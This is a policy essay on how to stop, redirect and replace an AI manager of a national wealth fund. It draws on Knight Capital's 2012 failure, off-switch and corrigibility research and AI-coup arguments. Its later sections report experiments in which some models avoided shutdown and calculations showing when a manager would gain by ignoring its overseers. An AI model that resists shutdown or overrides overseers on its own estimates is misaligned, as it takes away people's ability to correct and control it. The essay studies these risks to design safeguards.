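A supermajority requirement makes it harder for one party to act alone. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund, so spending it would take the approval of two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters. The effect of such a requirement depends on whether it counts votes cast or all members. Norway's suspension had 83 percent of the votes cast, so a rule requiring two-thirds of those votes would not have stopped it. But the 85 members who voted for it were barely half of the 169 in total.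 A rule requiring two-thirds of all members would have needed 113 votes, and the measure would have failed unless more supporters had turned up. The same requirement could be disastrous if the manager were faulty, because any party with just over a third of the seats could keep it running, perhaps because its voters gained from the mistake.

If a faulty AI manager wasted a tenth of the invented fund's 300 billion of new capital each year, a six-month delay in correcting it would cost 15 billion. The same delay would also stop a government from moving the 300 billion into marginal districts before an election four months away.

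An expert veto gives the decision to people outside the government. In Singapore's version, the government may not spend reserves built up by earlier governments without the consent of the elected president, who must consult a council of advisers. If the president refuses against the council's advice, parliament can overrule the president by a two-thirds vote. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the president approved the first such withdrawal, of S$4.9 billion. Such a veto can stop raids on a fund, but its effectiveness depends on who appoints the experts. Experts who helped choose an AI manager might also be slow to admit it was failing.

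All of these designs use the same procedure for stopping the AI manager and for redirecting its investments. Redirecting investments always gives someone control of money, but stopping the manager need not, so a legislature could set a separate procedure for each. The fund's board, the national auditor or a third of parliament could each stop the manager at once. The fund would then move to a fallback portfolio, set by a simple holding rule that treats all companies alike. Only a two-thirds majority of all members of parliament could change what the manager invests in, and only after a public delay.

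| Design | Against a faulty manager nobody can stop | Against a government that captures the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Published directive | Strong, since a minister can act in days | Weak if the abuse is popular |
| Supermajority | Weak, since a minority can block the correction | Strong against a single party |
| Delay | Weak, since losses continue | Strong against plans tied to an election |
| Expert veto | Depends on whether the experts will admit a mistake | Strong while the experts stay independent |
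| Separate keys | Strong, since several bodies can stop it | Strong if the fallback rule favours nobody |

Separate keys come closest to Lohmann's condition, because a government that stopped the manager for corrupt reasons would gain little from it. But Norway's suspension suggests that a stop may not be neutral. Pausing exclusions meant the fund kept every technology share, as ministers wanted. The suspension is also lasting longer than the year or so that Stoltenberg told parliament to expect. A vote on the new rules is likely only in mid-2027, according to Blueconomy's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari degli alleati*.

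The legislature should therefore write the fallback rule in advance, and every stop should expire after, say, 30 days unless an ordinary majority renews it. An expiry date also limits a minority that wants to halt the fund repeatedly to extract concessions. A government with a majority could still renew the stop for years, though it could not steer the money. New companies would suffer during that time, since no simple rule can choose between them well.

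### What an AI manager changes

Human central bankers have long terms and protection from dismissal because a banker who fears for his job may do what the government wants. Much of this argument does not apply to an AI manager, which has no career, pension or reputation to protect. If nothing in its training leads it to resist replacement, legislatures can let people stop it on a day's notice without making it more obedient to the government in the meantime.

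Some foreign threats would also stop working if an AI system managed the fund. Graham could threaten to refuse visas to the people who run Norway's fund, but an AI system does not need one. Tariff threats would still work, because tariffs hurt the whole country and put pressure on its ministers. A foreign government could also threaten to cut off access to the model if the supplier were in its territory.

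However, whoever controls an AI manager's instructions needs hardly anyone's cooperation. A minister who wanted Norway's fund to favour his friends would have to get the order past a board, a chief executive, lawyers and portfolio managers. Any of them could object, resign or call a newspaper. The public learned from Coyne's resignation and Brandtzæg's threat that something was wrong. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that leaders who abuse power have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove that check. In the invented fund, one new paragraph in the manager's instructions could change who gets 300 billion of capital and who sits on 2,000 boards, and the manager would start applying it the same afternoon.

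In Lohmann's terms, AI removes nearly all of the deterrent to an override, so the law has to restore it. Interference is easier to detect with an AI manager, because an auditor can read its instructions and compare them with the approved version, whereas a minister can influence a human manager over lunch and leave no trace. The auditor's check works only if nobody can influence the system by another route, such as a private message, a doctored data source or a request to the supplier's engineers. The fund would need software that rejects any change to the instructions unless several people have signed it, and those people should not all answer to the same minister. The software should send each signed change to the auditor and publish it before it takes effect.

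An AI manager should therefore be easier to stop than a human one, but harder to redirect. The weak point is how the people who control it are chosen. A party that stayed in office for ten years could appoint the board, the auditor and most of the signatories. Staggered terms longer than a parliament's would slow this down. Reserving some appointments for the opposition would do more, because a government could not fill those seats however long it stayed in office.

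## Stopping, replacing and unwinding an AI manager

People with the legal authority to stop an AI manager also need a way to do it within minutes and a plan for managing the portfolio afterwards. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no procedure for stopping its trading software when it failed on 1 August 2012. The software sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

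### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault in Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. When orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, the old function started up. It no longer counted the shares it had traded, so it kept trading after it had filled each order. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

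Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen.

The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians therefore tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began running the old function too.

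A fund should decide in advance what counts as abnormal and who disconnects the AI manager, and staff should disconnect it before they look for the cause. An earlier version of the software is a safe replacement only if someone has tested it recently. Limits on trading speed would also reduce the damage from a fault. If a fund may trade at most 2 billion a day, a faulty manager could trade the full amount in the first minute. Adding a limit of 5 million a minute would cap trading during a 45-minute fault at 225 million.

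### When it pays a machine to wait for approval

Knight's router could not resist the people who tried to stop it, but a system capable of running a fund might be able to, for instance by persuading the board to wait. An AI manager's correctability, the practical ability of authorised people to change, stop or replace it, therefore depends partly on how the system behaves.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine aims to do what is good for her but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to approve it or press the switch.

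Suppose an AI manager is considering a merger that would be worth 10 billion to citizens with probability 0.6 and would cost them 12 billion with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 billion.

If the overseers can always tell a good merger from a bad one, they will approve the good one and block the bad one. Waiting for them is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 billion, so a manager that wants the best result for citizens has a reason to keep its off switch working. But if the overseers make the wrong choice at rate e, waiting is worth

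0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e.

This falls to 1.2 billion when e is about 44 percent. Above that error rate, the manager calculates that ignoring the overseers would serve citizens better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

The threshold also depends on the manager's confidence. If it puts the chance that a merger is good at 95 percent, waiting stops being worthwhile once the overseers err more than about 6 percent of the time. Designers could make the manager less confident, but then it would choose worse actions. In the paper's simulations, this loss in performance grew with the number of actions the machine could choose from, and a fund's manager would have thousands.

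### Overseers who know less than the manager

A board that no longer understands the portfolio may do little better than guess. If it is wrong half the time, waiting for its decision is worth 0.6 billion, half as much as acting alone. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, reached a similar result even for people who reason perfectly. In their game, the human and the machine want the same thing, but each may see only part of the situation. If the machine knows everything the human knows, it does at least as well by never waiting for her.

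If the machine can pass on everything it has seen, the human can safely make every decision. But smaller improvements, such as giving the human more information or allowing limited communication, sometimes mean that the machine waits for the human less often in the best joint plan.

Overseers therefore need to know something that the manager does not. Even a board that cannot understand the portfolio may know better than the manager whether citizens would accept the closure of a town's steelworks. The board should keep the final say on decisions where such knowledge matters most and have its own sources of information on the other decisions.

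These calculations also use the manager's own estimates, which may be part of the fault. Suppose the true chance of a good merger is 30 percent instead of 60. The manager then loses 5.4 billion on average by acting alone, and a board that decided by coin toss would halve that loss. The power to stop the manager should therefore never depend on the manager's own assessment of whether stopping is wise.

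### Whether designers can build correctability in

The off-switch result assumes that the machine is already trying to serve the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that mistakes in the programmed objective can remove the machine's reason to obey an order to shut down. For example, the fund's designers might tell its manager that citizens' welfare depends only on the payout, but leave it uncertain how large a payout citizens prefer. The manager could treat an order to stop as evidence about the right payout, but it could never conclude that welfare also depends on other things.

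*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why it is hard to add a shutdown button to a system that maximises a score. Suppose an AI manager's expected score is 100 if it keeps running, and its designers also give it a score for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the shutdown score is 50, the manager does better by preventing anyone from pressing the button, and if it is 150, by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A shutdown score of exactly 100 removes both incentives but also leaves the manager with no reason to repair a broken button.

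Soares and colleagues wanted a system that shuts down on command, neither prevents nor causes the command, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise does its job. They knew of no design that met all these requirements. They also considered penalties for deceiving people inadequate, because the system would still benefit from finding a form of deception that the penalties did not cover.

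The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that researchers have overstated the problem. An urgent request to stop is itself evidence that something is badly wrong, he says, so a system that cares at all about what people want has a reason to comply. He also argues that today's models generalize from their training, so a model that has learned to obey such requests will probably obey them in unfamiliar situations too.

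The experiments he reviews partly support him. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others. In a separate test of three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour by explaining exactly how to comply.

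Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes that threaten humanity, and he is right that a test with mathematics problems is weak evidence about those. A fund needs a higher standard, because a manager that ignored one stop order in 50 could do great damage without threatening humanity. AI developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. A fund should therefore test whether its manager obeys a stop order, but stopping the manager should not depend on its cooperation. The separate program that checks its trades can block them all, and banks and company registries can stop accepting its instructions.

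Another proposal, which builds on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is to train systems to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad objects that such a system gives up whatever it could have achieved by running longer. Giving that up seems acceptable in a fund, since the manager should not be working to extend its own appointment.

### What remains after the manager stops

Stopping the router still left Knight with the $6.65 billion of positions the router had built up. A fund that stopped its AI manager would likewise be left with shares, half-built factories and signed contracts.

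Selling unwanted shares pushes down their price. Knight's own trades show how strong this effect can be. In 37 stocks its orders made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the prices of those stocks moved by more than 10 percent. Traders often estimate the effect of a large sale with a square-root rule:

price fall ≈ σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is the typical daily price movement, Q is the amount for sale and V is the amount that normally changes hands in a day. Suppose the invented fund wants to sell 1 trillion of shares, a tenth of its holdings. If 10 billion of shares change hands on a normal day and prices typically move by 1 percent, the fall is 1 × √100, or 10 percent. The average sale would take place about 6.7 percent below the starting price, which would cost the fund 67 billion. Its remaining 9 trillion would also lose 900 billion on paper. Under the turnover limit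 of 2 billion a day, the sale would also take about two years.

The true fall would probably be much larger. Researchers have mostly tested the rule on orders no bigger than a few days' trading, and this one equals 100 days' worth. Private owners would have to increase their holdings by 40 percent.

If the fund sells domestic shares at a low price after a stop, citizens who buy them gain what the fund loses. The country as a whole loses mainly when foreigners buy the shares at that price or when companies have to raise money while their share prices are low. In most cases, the fund should therefore keep its domestic shares after a stop and sell only where holding them would do more harm.

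Many decisions cannot be reversed by buying or selling in a market. Undoing a merger after a year means dividing staff, customers and computer systems that the companies have already combined. A steelworks that has let its furnaces go cold may never reopen. The best protection is a waiting period before such decisions take effect, because stopping the AI manager during that period cancels them at almost no cost.

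A 30-day stop would delay roughly 25 billion of new capital for companies. A company that has already ordered machinery for a new factory could go bankrupt if the next instalment does not arrive.

### A fallback portfolio

Norway could easily write a rule for what its fallback portfolio should hold, because the fund could hold its benchmark. At the fund's long-run average active return, a month in the fallback would cost about $0.5 billion.

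The invented fund needs rules for more than its shares.

| Task | Fallback rule | What the rule leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | Keep them | Whether to accept a takeover bid |
| Payout to citizens | Pay the percentage set by law | Little, for a year or so |
| Capital already promised | Pay each instalment when it is due | Whether to abandon a project that was a mistake |
| New capital | Let companies keep a fixed share of their profits | Start-ups, and companies that need more than they earn |
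| Board seats | Extend directors' terms by up to a year | Whether to dismiss a director who is doing harm |

The rule for promised capital should not cover suspected fraud or projects that the manager approved after it went wrong. People would have to identify those projects, and they might not know when the fault began. The fund could give a human committee an emergency reserve of, say, 10 billion to lend to sound companies that would otherwise run out of cash. The reserve would cover some urgent cases but not a year's worth of new ventures. The longer the fallback lasted, the more capital would go to companies that were already profitable.

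A replacement manager would need a full list of the fund's commitments and the reasons for each. If it used the same underlying AI model as the old manager, it might repeat the mistake that led to the stop. The old manager should have no part in choosing, training or instructing its replacement, because it could pass on the same fault.

### How people lose the skill to take over

The emergency committee and the people who judge a replacement would need experience in choosing investments, but an AI manager would take away most of their practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation removes the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but they still have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

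Recent evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results for 1,443 procedures done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

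Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the decline.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and in 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors found more with AI, but showed no clear gain or loss when they worked without it again.

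The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI in some of their procedures, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Even if so, a fund that suddenly stopped using its AI manager would have to make its first decisions when staff were most out of practice. The doctors also carried out every procedure themselves, with or without AI, whereas staff who had watched an AI manager for five years would not have chosen any investments in that time.

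Airline pilots are a closer comparison. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed. Choosing investments is almost entirely this kind of thinking.

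In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. To keep its staff in practice, a fund could similarly reserve part of its new capital permanently for people to invest. Reading the AI manager's proposals would not be enough practice, because reviewers tend to accept what a machine suggests.

### Handing over in stages

A fund can increase the AI manager's authority gradually to keep its people in practice and limit the damage from an early mistake. The invented fund, with 300 billion of new capital a year, could do this in four stages.

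| Stage | What the AI manager controls | Conditions for moving up | Reasons for moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, at least 1 year | Nothing; it records decisions that nobody carries out | Its forecasts are accurate and it finds most planted flaws | None |
| Small allocation, at least 2 years | 3 billion a year | It obeys the mandate, and the auditor can replay its decisions | One serious breach, or one failure to stop |
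| Larger allocation, at least 3 years | 30 billion a year | Early projects meet their costs and dates, and staff pass drills without the AI | The same, or two years of overconfident forecasts |
| Main manager | Up to 240 billion a year | None | The same, or staff failing two drills in a row |

In shadow running, the AI manager receives the same applications as the human committee and files its decisions before seeing the committee's. This is cheap and safe, but it doesn't show how companies would respond if the AI controlled the money. Applicants write for the committee at this stage, and some would tailor their applications to the AI once it could fund them. Giving the AI a small allocation exposes this problem while putting only 1 percent of new capital at risk.

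The conditions for moving up mostly concern conduct and forecasts, because it would take decades of investment returns to tell skill from luck. Even so, the manager needs at least six years to reach the top stage, and its supplier will probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then. If each new model had to start from the first stage, no manager would reach the top. But letting a new model inherit all of the old one's authority would give a system with no record control of 240 billion a year.

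A reasonable compromise is to run the new model in shadow for several months while the old one keeps working, then give it a tenth of the old one's budget for a year. The fund would need a contract keeping the old model available throughout. Six years of good conduct would still be useful evidence about the company that operates the AI, the checking software and the fund's own staff, since these change less often than the model.

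To test whether it can cope without the AI manager, the fund should switch it off without warning for one week each quarter and have people take its decisions. The drill should measure how long the last order takes to stop, how many applications staff can decide in the week, and how many planted flaws they find. At the top stage, people would allocate about 18 billion a year during drills. If their projects returned 1 percentage point less a year than the AI's would have, each year's drills would cost the fund about 180 million a year for as long as those projects ran, which is modest for what the fund would learn.

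Drills can themselves cause losses. In October 2011 Knight used made-up data to test its disaster recovery over a weekend, and one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send faulty orders.

Moving down will be harder than moving up, because people get used to a manager that has worked well for years. Moves down should therefore happen automatically when one of the listed events occurs, and every move up should require a board vote. The fund must also have enough people to take over. If staff normally invest 60 billion a year and the AI manager drops from 240 billion to 30 billion, staff would have another 210 billion to allocate. They could not immediately handle 270 billion, four and a half times their usual amount,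 so most of the additional money would have to follow the fallback rule until the fund had hired and trained more people.
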